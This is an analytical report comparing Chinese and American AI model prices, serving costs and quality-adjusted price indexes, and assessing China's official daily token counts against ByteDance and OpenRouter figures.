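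Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, a business newsletter article, argued that K3 reportedly needed so many more tokens than Sol that its price advantage disappeared. Kylon made the same argument, saying that K3 used almost twice as many output tokens at half the price.

Measurements by Artificial Analysis (2026) mostly support the objection, at least in the comparison with Sol. On the Artificial Analysis index, K3 cost an average of $0.94 per task and Sol cost $1.04. K3 was therefore only about 10% cheaper per task, although its list price was 40% to 50% lower, which implies that it used roughly 1.5 to 1.8 times as many tokens.

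But Opus 4.8 cost $1.80 per task, and Artificial Analysis rated it about as capable as K3. Sol was slightly more capable than either. K3 was therefore about half the price of Opus 4.8 but offered no clear saving over OpenAI's Sol, so each side of the dispute could choose the comparison that supported its case. The fairest conclusion is that K3 was competitively priced. "A fraction of the cost" better describes V4 Pro, which cost $0.04 per task while its 75% discount was still in effect, although it scored 13 points lower on the index.

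K3 used 21% fewer output tokens on the index than Moonshot's previous model, K2.6. On long office tasks, however, Artificial Analysis found that K3 used 120,000 output tokens per task, compared with 42,000 for K2.6. K3's output tokens also cost more, at $15 per million instead of $4, so the output for one office task cost $1.80 instead of $0.17. K3 did the work far better, but it took 56 minutes per task, about two and a half times as long as Fable 5, and the prices don't account for the time a customer spends waiting.

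The list-price advantage was gone by October. *Precios API modelos chinos IA 2026* (Blanco, 2026) lists Kimi K3.1 Pro at $2 and $10, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5.

### What it costs the provider

Providers rarely publish their own costs, so outsiders estimate them from the hardware. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Performance per Dollar* estimates that a large cloud company serving K3 at 102 tokens a second per user would spend $0.16 per million tokens on Nvidia's B300 chips and $4.85 on its older H200s. An hour on a B300 costs less than twice as much as an hour on an H200, but the B300 produces vastly more. (These estimates count all tokens together, so comparing them directly with K3's $15 output price would be a mistake.)

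A thirtyfold difference between two Nvidia chips is far larger than the price gap between K3 and its American rivals, so an American host with new chips could serve a Chinese model much more cheaply than a Chinese host with old ones.

Faster service also costs more. At 152 tokens a second, K3's estimated cost on the B300 nearly doubles, to $0.30. SemiAnalysis explains in an earlier article that providers can lower their cost per token by serving more users on each chip at once, which makes each user wait longer. Some services may therefore be cheap because they are slow.

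### What a low price shows about a country

Low prices for Chinese models could come from efficiency, but also from cheap power, thin margins, subsidies, a price war or weak demand. People often treat these prices as proof of efficiency, though several of the other causes would be bad for the companies involved.

Open weights allow a test of the subsidy explanation. If a developer sells below its serving cost, an independent host of the same model should have to charge more, since it has no reason to lose money promoting someone else's model. Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* lists fresh input at $1.32 and output at $3.96, the same as DeepSeek's peak prices. Doubleword also matches Moonshot's prices for K3. It may have copied the developers' price lists, but it presumably expects to cover its costs. Doubleword's price for cached V4 input is three times DeepSeek's peak rate, though, so the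 example job would cost $0.59 there and $0.42 at DeepSeek.

DeepSeek's spring prices are less likely to have been profitable. In the second half of November, V4 Pro's output price on OpenRouter never fell below $1.50, well above the $0.87 that DeepSeek had charged until August. Either DeepSeek ran the model much more efficiently than other hosts or it accepted very low margins, possibly losses. It could afford losses, since The Next Web's *DeepSeek’s V4-Flash is the cheapest well-known AI model to run* reports that the company had raised more than $7 billion from outside investors. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek to make permanent 75% price cut* (2026) mentions a larger supply of Huawei's Ascend 950 chips as another possible explanation, but DeepSeek didn't say whether that was the reason.

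Differences in margins could explain a large price gap even if the models were equally efficient. *Kimi* (2026), by the venture capital firm Wing, estimates that closed labs keep more than 80% of their revenue from selling model access after serving costs, while companies serving open models keep 40% to 45%. At those margins, a job that costs $1 to serve would sell for at least $5 from a closed lab and about $1.75 from a company serving an open model. Stratechery doubts that Chinese models are cheaper to serve and thinks American prices are high because demand exceeds the supply of chips.

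*Blazing hot IPOs, an AI agent craze* (Gordon, 2026) reports that Zhipu lost about $680 million in 2025 on revenue of $105 million, but research spending drove the loss, so it doesn't show whether Zhipu sold its tokens below cost. Audited accounts that separate serving costs from research would help answer that question.

DeepSeek V3 is efficient partly because it activates only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, which cuts the arithmetic about 18-fold (Du 2026, *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*). Du also finds no significant difference between American and Chinese labs in training cost per unit of compute, which suggests that cheaper inputs aren't the main reason for low Chinese training budgets.

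Du's argument about prices is weaker. DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens for R1, and OpenAI charged $15 for o1. Du infers that o1's price reflected market power, since nobody could profitably sell reasoning at $0.55 if it were inherently expensive. But this assumes that DeepSeek made a profit at $0.55, which is what needs to be shown. A better test would be to run Chinese and American models of equal ability on the same chips at the same speed and compare the cost per solved task. Outsiders can't do this with closed American models because they don't have the weights.

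Cheap electricity can't explain much of the difference in token prices. If a B300, with its cooling and its share of the server, draws two kilowatts and electricity costs eight cents a kilowatt-hour, its power costs 16 cents an hour, about 7% of the $2.26 an hour that SemiAnalysis estimates the chip costs its owner. China's spare generating capacity may matter more for how many data centers it can build.

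A price war is easier to detect, because prices can change faster than costs. In July, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% three weeks after launching it, and its costs surely hadn't fallen that much. DeepSeek's permanent price cut in May also came while costs were rising. Yicai's *China's DeepSeek to Make 75% Discount on Flagship V4-Pro AI Model Permanent* reports that prices for high-bandwidth memory had risen more than sixfold in six months and that some cloud providers were raising their own prices steeply. Both examples suggest that competition was setting prices in both countries.

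Evidence from the summer of 2026 suggests that demand was strong enough to keep Chinese companies' chips busy. Moonshot was turning away new K3 subscribers. Engadget's *DeepSeek's AI models are about to cost four times more* reports that DeepSeek said its new peak prices were meant to "allocate resources more reasonably". Charging double during Chinese office hours makes sense only if those hours are busy. Yicai's *China’s DeepSeek Warns of ‘Significant’ Price Increase After Undercutting US AI Rivals* reports that Tencent Cloud had already raised its prices twice that year and Zhipu three times.

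Chinese companies follow different pricing strategies. *The Price of Intelligence* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) describes some competing on cost, others on performance, and at least one charging frontier prices for frontier capability.

### Tasks with no price

A low token price helps less as the success rate falls. K3 finished the simulated attack on a company network about a sixth as often as the strongest American model, so each K3 attempt would have to cost less than about a sixth as much for K3 to be cheaper per finished attack.

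K3 never took full control of a target on ExploitBench, so there is no way to calculate its price per success. More attempts might eventually have worked.

CAISI's method would average costs only over tasks that both models solved. GPT-5.5 led V4 by 39 points on the hacking puzzles, so the method would exclude at least 39 of every 100 puzzles because GPT-5.5 solved them and V4 didn't. V4 might look very cheap on the rest, but a buyer who needs one of the excluded puzzles solved would have to pay for GPT-5.5 or hire a person.

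## Price indexes that hold model quality constant

CAISI's comparison of DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini gives the price gap between two models in one spring. A price index tracks a whole market over months or years, which is hard when the products keep improving. Economists had the same problem with computers, and the regression they used could also estimate how much less a Chinese model costs than an American one of equal capability.

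Government statisticians need price indexes mainly to turn spending into quantities. Suppose a country's spending on AI services rises by 20% in a year. If prices fell by 7%, the country bought 29% more AI, and if they fell by 40%, it bought twice as much. Both rates of price decline come from the same study of the same market, and they differ only in how the index handles quality.

### Why computers needed a different index

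The simplest index is a matched-model index, which follows the prices of the same products from month to month, so nobody has to measure quality. But it relies on sellers cutting the price of an old product when a better one appears. If a new computer does twice the work for the same price and the seller halves the price of the old one, the index falls. If the seller instead keeps the old price until the old computer sells out, the index doesn't move, although buyers now get twice as much for their money.

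A hedonic price index uses a regression of price on quality to estimate the price change at constant quality. Louis Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute reviews the method's history in *The Price of Intelligence: A Quality-Adjusted Price Index for AI Services* (2026). Later work on information technology followed the approach of hedonic indexes for computers, which measured quality by characteristics such as clock speed, memory and hard-disk size. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel measured the quality of microprocessors by benchmark scores and found that the official matched-model index understated the fall in chip prices once the posted prices of existing chips had largely stopped changing.

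AI developers mostly price like those chipmakers. They launch a better model at about the price of the one it replaces and leave the old model's price unchanged, though DeepSeek has repeatedly changed V4's prices. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics still uses matched models, with no hedonic adjustment, for software in the consumer price index.

### Three models and two months

The regression is

log p = α + βθ + δ

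where p is a model's price, θ is its capability and δ is the effect of the month, which is zero in the first month. The constant α sets the overall price level, and β is how much the natural log of the price rises with each unit of capability. Because the regression already allows for capability, δ is the change in price since the first month for a model of the same capability.

Suppose a market has two models in month one and a third arrives in month two:

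| Capability | Price in month one | Price in month two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5 | $5 |
| 2 | $10 | $10 |
| 3 | not on sale | $10 |

The matched-model index shows no change because neither old model changed price. The new model can't affect the index until month three, when there is an earlier price to compare with.

The regression estimates β at 0.416, so each extra unit of capability goes with a price about 52% higher. The average log price rises by 0.116 in month two, because there is another $10 model on sale. Average capability rises from 1.5 to 2, and at that β the improvement would justify a rise of 0.208. So

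δ = 0.116 − 0.416 × 0.5 = −0.092

which is a fall of about 9%.

The estimated price drop is only 9% because the regression gives each of the two old models, which are still on sale at their old prices, as much weight as the new one. In month one the price doubled with each unit of capability, so a model of capability 3 should have cost $20, and the new one costs $10. If every customer switched to the new model, 9% would badly understate their gain.

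The result also depends on how far apart the capability scale places the models. If the new model scored 2.1 instead of 3, it would still be the best of the three, but the estimated fall would be only about 2%.

### Zhu's index

Zhu collected 21,024 list prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers, mostly from archived web pages. Each price weights input and output token prices three to one and does not account for caching or private discounts. The study covers text and code, not images or video.

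Zhu built the capability scale from 4,605 benchmark scores for 782 models, using a statistical model related to the IRT models behind CAISI's and Epoch AI's ratings. Few benchmarks stay useful for long, so Zhu linked old and new models through ten "anchor" benchmarks that had enough results from both before and after July 2024. Of the 782 models, 500 had both a price and a capability estimate.

Because the premium for capability was shrinking, Zhu ran the regression on overlapping 13-month windows instead of once over the whole period, then chained together the last monthly change from each window. In the simplest version of the calculation, β fell from 1.24 to 0.63 per standard deviation of capability.

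From January 2025 to July 2026, the matched-model index fell about 7% a year (0.07 in logs), and the hedonic index fell about 40% a year (0.51 in logs). The 95% interval for the hedonic rate is wide, from 10% to 59% a year (0.11 to 0.89 in logs). A fall of x in logs is a proportional fall of 1 − e⁻ˣ.

The average list price of the models on sale rose slightly over the period, by 0.07 a year in logs. All of the fall in quality-adjusted prices came from rising capability, which contributed 0.58 a year.

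The fall also came in steps. Half of it occurred in February and September 2025, and in both months it came almost entirely from new models, while the prices of models already on sale hardly changed. The most important new model in February was DeepSeek-R1, which accounted for about a third of that month's fall. In September it was OpenAI's small GPT-5 nano.

From January to July 2026 the index rose by a net 0.05, with an interval from a fall of 0.19 to a rise of 0.28, so the data don't establish a change in either direction. Price increases at Chinese providers that year may be part of the reason the index didn't fall.

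Zhu's first version put the annual fall at 0.73 instead of 0.51 because its data ran through August 2026. August was the only month priced from live web pages instead of archived ones, and Zhu could match only nine of July's 295 listings to August's. The 203 models that Zhu could price in both months under any listing had a median price change of zero, so the large August drop was mostly due to the change of source. That is a convincing reason to exclude August, although dropping a month after seeing its effect usually deserves suspicion. The exclusion also made the headline result smaller.

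The index weights all models equally, regardless of how much they are used. Zhu could test the effect of weighting by use only for 56 models in 2025, using token counts from OpenRouter. Weighting these models by tokens increased their measured annual price decline from 86% to 95% (from 1.94 to 3.07 in logs). Prices probably fell faster for buyers than the main index implies, but the size of the difference can't be assumed to hold for all 500 models.

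Buyers care most about the price of a completed task, but Zhu couldn't establish that it fell. Three versions of the calculation gave a rise of 0.31 a year, a rise of 0.79 and a fall of 0.48, and all three intervals include zero. The token counts are the weak point, because Artificial Analysis measured each model's tokens per task only once, in the summer of 2026, and Zhu had to assume that the model had always used that many. Zhu has withdrawn the per-task result reported in the first version of the study.

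### Six suspect benchmarks

Zhu's range of 0.34 to 0.89 for the annual fall comes from two choices. One is how to treat the error in each model's estimated capability. The method Zhu chose in advance draws 20 plausible values for each model within its margin of error and averages the results. Because the draws don't use prices, they weaken the estimated link between price and capability and make the index fall more slowly. A second method, regression calibration, pulls uncertain estimates toward the average for models that appeared in the same month. A third method treats every estimate as exact.

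The other choice is which benchmarks to trust as anchors:

| Treatment of error | Annual fall in logs, all ten anchors | Annual fall in logs, without six suspect anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible values | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Regression calibration | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Estimates treated as exact | 0.89 | 0.38 |

Zhu identified the suspect anchors by looking for signs of contamination, which should make newer models score higher on a test than their results elsewhere would predict. Of the nine anchors with enough data, six favored models from some years over equally capable models from others. This fits contamination, but models from different years also differ in other ways, such as whether they reason before answering. Comparing models from before and after each benchmark's publication would be a cleaner test, but Zhu couldn't run it on seven of the ten anchors because they are older than nearly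 every model in the study.

Zhu then rebuilt the scale without the six suspects. The ranking of the models hardly changed (correlation 0.998), but the annual fall shrank by 0.40 under regression calibration and by 0.51 when the estimates were treated as exact. Under plausible values it shrank by only 0.17, and the interval around that difference includes zero.

The index changed so much because the gaps between the models' estimated capabilities changed relative to their prices. When the estimates were treated as exact, the typical β dropped from 1.00 to 0.48, so each unit of improvement was worth about half as much in price. The average model on sale still improved by roughly one and a half standard deviations, about as much as before. The toy example had the same weakness when the new model's capability moved from 3 to 2.1.

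This problem affects a capability lag less. The lag measures how long ago the leader passed the follower's level, which depends mainly on the order of the models, so two scales that agree this closely on order should give similar lags in months. The gap in index points, like the price index, depends on the spacing between model scores.

Without the suspect anchors, the three methods nearly agree, at 0.34 to 0.38. That range is not conclusive, because the list of suspect anchors comes from Zhu's own test, the four that remain may be suspect too, and two of the three intervals in that column include zero. In all six cases, the central estimate is that the hedonic index falls at least 4.7 times as fast as the matched-model index.

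### The cheapest model that reaches a level

Most other studies of AI prices fix a benchmark score and follow the price of the cheapest model that reaches it. Their rates are far higher than Zhu's.

In *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks*, a study for Epoch AI, Cottier, Snodin and colleagues (2025) set a threshold on each of six benchmarks whenever a new model beat all earlier ones. For each threshold, they listed the successively cheaper models that reached it and fitted a trend line to their prices. GPT-4 scored 33% on GPQA-Diamond and cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. By December 2024, Microsoft's Phi 4 had beaten that score at $0.12 per million tokens, and the trend line for that threshold falls 40-fold a year. Across all benchmarks and thresholds, prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold.

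Some of those levels are low, such as GPT-4's 33% on GPQA-Diamond, a four-option multiple-choice test on which guessing gets about 25%.

*The Price of Progress* by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) measured the cost of running a whole benchmark instead of the price per token. It used a regression much like a hedonic one, relating log cost to benchmark score and date, and included only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. From April 2024 to November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell five- to ten-fold a year.

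In the most recent of these studies, *The plunging price of thought*, Emberson and Roodman (2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. They found that it has fallen 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. That is four times as fast as the price of DNA sequencing fell, according to Roodman and Bye (2026) in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. Their example is OpenAI's o3, which in January 2025 could score 75% on GPQA-Diamond for about 30 cents a question. By mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Luna got roughly the same score for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold decline in under 18 months, as Tabarrok (2026) reports in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*. This is an extreme case, since at the average rate of 13-fold a year the price would have fallen only about 47-fold in 18 months.

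The OECD publishes an index closer to what a statistical agency would want. André, Bétin and colleagues (2025) built it in *Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets* from models' prices, benchmark scores and providers. Their combined index for all types of model fell by about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025, which Zhu converts to 0.88 a year in logs. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) reports that the index for language models alone fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. Over those 27 months, the average decline was about 0.7 a year in logs, or roughly 50% a year.

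| Estimate | What it follows | Period | Annual fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, matched models | Token prices of the same models | January 2025 to July 2026 | 7% |
| Zhu, hedonic | Token prices at constant capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 40% |
| OECD | Quality-adjusted token prices of language models | January 2024 to April 2026 | about 50% |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a given score, most efficient models | April 2024 to November 2025 | 80% to 90% |
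| Emberson and Roodman | Lowest cost of a given score | since 2023 | 92% |
| Cottier and colleagues | Lowest token price for a given score | 2021 to early 2025 | 89% to 99.9%, median 98% |

Part of the difference is that the bottom three rows follow the cheapest or most efficient models, while Zhu's index covers everything on sale. When Gundlach and colleagues included all the models in their data, their estimated rate of price decline dropped by almost half. But following the cheapest model doesn't always give a faster decline. In the toy example, the cheapest model of capability 2 or better costs $10 in both months, so this method shows no change, whereas the regression shows a fall of 9%.

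The starting point probably matters more. Cottier and colleagues begin each trend when a model has just reached a new level of capability, when its developer has no competitors at that level and can charge the most. Much of the later fall in price is the loss of this premium. Zhu also tracked the cheapest model above fixed levels of capability, but started in January 2025, when buyers could already choose from about 14 models above the lower level and about seven above the higher one. Prices in that series fell by only 37% a year at the lower level and 57% at the higher one. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern on GPQA-Diamond, where the cost of the highest band of scores fell 31-fold a year and that of the lowest band only 1.7-fold.

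Gundlach and colleagues offer other reasons why their estimated rate of price decline is lower than Cottier and colleagues'. Newer models, especially reasoning models, use more tokens, so the cost of a test falls more slowly than the price of a token. This must be part of it, but Cottier and colleagues left out reasoning models. They also checked the cost of running whole benchmarks and found broadly similar declines, with the largest difference being 200-fold a year for cost against 400-fold for token price. Gundlach and colleagues also suggest that the earlier study included the first years of the technology, when prices may have fallen unusually fast. That doesn't fit the earlier study's results, in which the median rate of decline rose from 50-fold to 200-fold a year after the team dropped all data from before 2024.

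The right rate depends on the question. A bank needs the fixed-level trend to estimate how soon hackers will be able to afford some current capability. To convert a country's AI spending into a quantity, an agency needs something like Zhu's index or the OECD's, because most customers don't buy the cheapest adequate model.

AI bills can also rise while the price of a fixed level of model quality falls. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available models rose three- to 18-fold a year because those models are larger and reason for longer. The OECD notes that agents use so many more tokens per task that the cost of using AI can rise even as token prices fall.

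### Adding a country to the regression

Because prices fall quickly, comparing prices from different months can exaggerate the price gap between countries. At a 13-fold annual decline, the price of a given score drops to a little under a quarter in seven months, the average Chinese lag from 2023 to 2025. A Chinese model that matches a seven-month-old American model at a quarter of that model's launch price may only be keeping up with the general trend. A fair comparison needs prices from the same month, and the month effect in the regression adjusts for differences in timing.

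Economists could then estimate the price gap between the two countries by adding one more term:

log p = α + βθ + δ + γC

Here C is 1 for a model from a Chinese developer and 0 for one from an American developer. The coefficient γ is the gap in log price between Chinese and American models of equal capability in the same month. Suppose American models of capability 1, 2 and 3 cost $5, $10 and $20, while Chinese models of capability 1 and 2 cost $2.50 and $5. Then γ is −0.69, meaning Chinese models cost half as much.

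The same term could represent the country of the host, the company selling access, instead of the developer's. The two can differ because American cloud companies sell Chinese open-weight models. A regression with both terms could separate a discount on Chinese models from a discount at Chinese hosts, if hosts in both countries sell enough of the same models.

Two published results come close to estimating γ. In one, Du compared token prices from American and Chinese sellers up to March 2026 and found no significant difference in how fast they fell (p = 0.521). The test compares only the speed of the fall, so one country's prices could still be far below the other's. It is also weak, because only nine of the 62 price records in the time series come from Chinese companies.

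*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) used data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's cloud service and found that open-source models were 90% cheaper than closed models of the same intelligence. Since nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed, a country term in a price regression would pick up much of that discount. A 90% discount is also hard to reconcile with prices at the top of the market in late 2026, when Kimi K3.1 Pro had the same list price as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol.

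Adding a separate term for open-weight models would help, but the result would rely heavily on the few open-weight American models, such as Amazon's Ergo, and the few closed Chinese ones, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Only these models make it possible to separate the effect of nationality on price from the effect of openness, so one company's pricing decision could change the result.

Zhu has released the data and code, so an economist could label the models by country and run the regression fairly quickly. Interpreting γ would be harder, because several things could make it differ from the gap that people want to know about.

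If subsidies let a Chinese developer sell below cost, γ still gives the correct gap in what buyers pay, but it overstates how efficient Chinese AI is.

Recorded prices can miss discounts. A data set that lists V4 Pro's regular price would miss DeepSeek's 75% discount, a difference of 1.4 in logs. Zhu mentions one model that had three prices at launch: a temporary discount from its developer, the price recorded by an aggregator, and the prices charged by resellers. American labs may also give big customers large discounts, but those contracts are private, so the error could favor either country.

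Prices per token leave out how many tokens a model uses, which is why Kimi K3's price advantage over GPT-5.6 Sol mostly disappeared when measured per task. If Chinese models generally need more tokens, γ will make them look cheaper than they are. Blending input and output prices at a ratio of three tokens to one could make them look more expensive than they are for agents, because it ignores DeepSeek's very low price for cached input.

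Separate markets are a deeper problem. The regression assumes that buyers can choose among all the models, so that competition keeps prices in line with capability. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in mainland China, and some American companies and government agencies won't use Chinese ones. Each country may therefore have its own β, as well as its own currency to convert from. The gap would then be

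γ + (β_China − β_US) × θ

and it would be different at each level of capability. Chinese models could be far cheaper for simple work and no cheaper for hard work, and a single γ would hide this.

Tests that favor one country's models also bias γ. If benchmarks overstate Chinese capability by half a unit, the two Chinese models in the example have true capabilities of 0.5 and 1.5. American models at those levels would cost about $3.54 and $7.07, so the true discount is 29%, not 50%. In general, overstating Chinese capability by some amount overstates the log discount by β times that amount. Chinese developers' results have looked better on public coding tests than on private ones, which would make the discount seem too large. English-language tests would make it seem too small for a customer who works in Chinese.

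Even random error in the capability scores would bias γ, because it weakens the estimated β. Suppose Chinese models are half a standard deviation less capable on average, and the regression estimates β at 0.56 when it should be 1.00. Zhu typically got these two figures when using plausible values and when treating the capability estimates as exact. The regression would then attribute 0.5 × 0.44, or 0.22, of the Chinese models' lower log price to nationality instead of capability. Chinese models would look 20% cheaper even if they cost the same as American models of equal capability.

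When the best American model is well ahead of the best Chinese one, there is no Chinese model of similar quality to compare it with. The regression can still estimate a price for such a model, but only by extrapolating beyond the best Chinese model on sale.

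## Counts of tokens processed

A price index converts a country's AI spending into a quantity. China's government publishes a quantity directly, the number of tokens the country uses in a day. The American government publishes no equivalent, so comparisons often include the Chinese number without an American one.

### China's official series

| Date | Tokens a day |
|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 100 billion |
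| Start of 2025 | over 1 trillion |
| End of June 2025 | over 30 trillion |
| End of 2025 | 100 trillion |
| March 2026 | over 140 trillion |
| June 2026 | over 500 trillion |

Liu Liehong, the head of the National Data Administration, announced most of the figures up to March 2026, including the mid-2025 one that TechNode (2025) reported. The source of the June 2026 figure is less clear. TechNode doesn't name the body that compiled it, and People's Daily's *截至今年6月，中国日均词元调用量已突破五百万亿* (2026) repeats it in an article about an industry ministry plan. In July, the National Bureau of Statistics of China put daily use in the hundreds of trillions, which is consistent with the June figure. But in November, the blue book in *Libro azul de Wuzhen*, which draws on the administration's data, still gave March's figure of 140 trillion.

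Five hundred trillion tokens a day is about 700,000 for each of China's 700 million users of generative AI, close to the length of *War and Peace*. People can't have typed or read more than a tiny part of that.

The token count also grew much faster than computing power. Between March and June, the official count of AI computing power rose by 16%, while the token count rose about 3.6-fold. Electricity use is harder to inflate. National Business Daily's *全国日均词元调用量实现千倍级增长* (2026) reports that internet data services used just over 40% more electricity in 2026 than in the same months of 2025. The token count rose about 17-fold in the year to June.

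Better software explains part of the difference. Yicai's *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿* (2026) describes a technique that uses separate groups of chips to read prompts and write answers, which lets the same hardware handle 75% more requests and more than five times as much work on long texts. But the technique's inventors won a prize for it in 2025, so many companies had presumably adopted it before March. The June figure may count things that the March figure left out.

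A total of 500 trillion tokens a day is physically possible. Processing a token takes about two operations for each parameter the model activates, or 74 billion for a model like DeepSeek V3, which activates 37 billion. At that rate, 500 trillion tokens would take about a fifth of the operations China's AI chips could perform in a day at their rated speed. However, chips rarely get near their rated speed, and some are used for training. The total is more plausible if it includes a lot of cached input, which takes very little arithmetic.

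The figures for 2025 don't fit together well either. CnTechPost's *China's 2025 AI token usage hits 21.1 quadrillion amid exponential growth* (2026) gives the official total for the year, which averages 58 trillion a day. Assuming steady growth between the published daily figures gives a total of only about 15 quadrillion. To reach 21.1 quadrillion, use would have had to average about 100 trillion a day throughout the second half of the year, which is the level the administration reports for the end of December. The annual total may cover more kinds of use than the daily figures do. *2026年中国词元经济产业链全景分析报告* (2026), from the market research firm iiMedia, gives an even higher total of 24.6 quadrillion.

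### How the administration counts

The 2025 total appeared in the report on the administration's annual survey of data resources. The previous year's report, *全国数据资源调查报告（2024年）* (2025), had no token count. The survey behind it used about 14,400 valid responses, sampled companies by size and scaled the results up to the whole country.

The survey's rules, *全国数据资源统计调查制度* (2025), cover data technology companies with revenue above 20 million yuan, larger companies in other industries that run their own data centers, state bodies and laboratories. These organizations report once a year, by the end of February. Data technology companies report how many general-purpose AI models they have and how many times a week people use them, but the forms have no question about tokens. The administration may have added one later, but an annual survey can't produce a March figure by March 24, when Liu announced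 it. The monthly numbers must therefore come from another source, most likely the big providers.

Neither the rules nor Liu's reported remarks specify whether the count includes cached input, foreign customers of Chinese companies, or models that companies run on their own machines. The official terms in this field are still new. Xinhua's *Opinions sought for data terms standards* (2026) reports that a national committee was collecting comments on 22 draft standards for basic data terms in April 2026.

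### ByteDance's 120 trillion

ByteDance's figures can be used to check the official count. *Chinese AI models lead global token consumption* (Cheng, 2026) reported in early April that Tan Dai, who runs the company's cloud business, Volcano Engine, said its Doubao model was processing over 120 trillion tokens a day, twice as many as three months earlier. That would be 86% of the national total for March.

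Doubao's share of the national count is suspiciously high, and the growth figures are a bigger problem. If Doubao went from 60 trillion to 120 trillion tokens while the country went from 100 trillion to 140 trillion, then Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek and all other providers together fell from 40 trillion to 20 trillion during a boom in AI agents. The two counts much more likely cover different things. ByteDance may include use inside its own apps, or outside China, that the administration leaves out.

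Cheng also reports that 140 business customers each use over 1 trillion Doubao tokens a day. Together they would use over 140 trillion a day, which is more than Doubao's total, so the threshold is probably 1 trillion tokens since the customer signed up.

In *How China overtook the US in AI token usage*, Yang (2026), a strategy professor at the business school CEIBS, accepts the 86% figure without question and concludes that one company dominates Chinese use. Yang thinks AI-generated video is the main cause, because a single video can take tens of millions of tokens. At 20 million tokens each, six million videos a day would use as many tokens as Doubao processes daily. Video may well account for a large share of Doubao's tokens, but Yang gives no breakdown.

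### The missing American total

Yang also collected the closest American equivalents. Google processed about 14 trillion tokens a day in the last quarter of 2025 through its API, which lets developers' programs send requests to a model. OpenAI processed about 8.6 trillion a day in October 2025. Yang reports that Microsoft processed over 500 trillion in the first half of 2025, or 2.8 trillion a day. But that total comes from a July earnings call, and Microsoft's financial year ends in June, so it may cover twelve months, which would halve the daily figure.

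Together the three come to about 25 trillion tokens a day, a quarter of China's figure for the end of 2025. The American total is incomplete, so this gap doesn't show that China used four times as many tokens. The total covers developers' API use but not the billions of requests that people type into apps like ChatGPT, and it leaves out Anthropic, Meta, Amazon and xAI.

Adding more companies wouldn't solve the problem, because some tokens would be counted more than once. If a developer's request goes through a marketplace to an OpenAI model on Microsoft's servers, all three companies could include its tokens in their totals. A national total needs someone to set one counting rule and enforce it. Chinese law requires companies in the administration's survey to answer truthfully. No American agency collects token counts, so companies choose when to publish them and for which products.

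### Why tokens are not a common unit

Even a complete American total would be hard to compare with the Chinese one, because a token is not a fixed amount of text. Each developer builds its own list of tokens from character sequences that occur often in sample text. A list built mostly from English text will include many whole English words but may need several tokens for a single Chinese character.

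According to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, Chinese text takes 11% to 64% more tokens than English on the American Claude and GPT models, but fewer than English on the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek. China's token total therefore probably understates how much text its models process.

Including cached input can change a token count far more than the language of the text does. An agent that reads two million cached tokens and 100,000 fresh ones and writes 50,000 has processed 2.15 million tokens with cached input and 150,000 without it, a 14-fold difference. If one country's total includes cached input and the other's doesn't, the comparison is useless for this kind of work.

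The amount of text per task also varies widely. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it gives a one-line answer. According to CGTN, coding agents use 10 to 50 times as many tokens as ordinary chat. Zheng Weimin, a computer scientist at the Chinese Academy of Engineering, says in Global Times' *Token calls exceed 140 trillion* (2026) that an agent planning a business trip could use up to 1,000 times as many tokens as a simple question. An Xiaopeng, a vice president of Alibaba Cloud, told a conference that agents' token use overtook people's own use in February 2026 (*China City News*, 中国城市报, 2026). If a country's companies switch from chatbots to agents, its token count will therefore rise much more than the amount of work finished.

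### Did Chinese models overtake American ones?

The 2026 headlines about Chinese models passing American ones mostly rest on data from OpenRouter, where developers can use over 400 models through one account. Cheng reports that in the week ending April 5, Chinese models processed 12.96 trillion tokens there and American models processed 3.03 trillion. Chinese models had led for five straight weeks.

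The marketplace's total that week was 27 trillion tokens, according to Yang, so the two national figures leave out 11 trillion. French, Korean and other models are unlikely to have produced that much. The national totals probably include only the models near the top of the ranking, which favors the country whose use is concentrated in a few popular models. If the missing tokens were split evenly between the two countries, China's lead would shrink from more than four to one to about two to one.

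Chinese models haven't led continuously. Xinhua's *1일 평균 사용량 140조 개 이상...中 토큰 경제, 新 성장 동력으로 부상* (2026) says that by July 26 they had led for 13 weeks in a row. That run began in late April, so American models must have been ahead again for at least a week after Cheng's article.

OpenRouter is also small. It processes 27 trillion tokens a week, or 3.9 trillion a day, less than half of what OpenAI alone had handled six months earlier. Its figures leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, users of consumer apps, and anyone who downloads a model and runs it privately. Programming accounts for over half of its traffic, according to a study that Yang cites.

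OpenRouter's users aren't typical customers either. A company that has settled on Claude has little reason to go through a marketplace, while a developer looking for the cheapest adequate model has good reason to. Developers outside China may also find OpenRouter the easiest way to pay for a Chinese model. All of this raises the Chinese share of tokens on OpenRouter.

Wang Peng, a researcher whom Cheng quotes, says that Chinese developers are only a little over 6% of OpenRouter's users and infers that many overseas users are adopting Chinese models. Yang quotes OpenRouter's chief operating officer, Chris Clark, saying that Chinese models are "disproportionately represented in agent workflows run by US companies." The rankings are decent evidence that Chinese models have spread abroad. They show very little about how much AI people in China use, and an American company's agent running on a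 Chinese model adds to AI diffusion in the United States. Token counts also don't show how many developers chose Chinese models, because a few companies running agents all day can outweigh thousands of occasional users.

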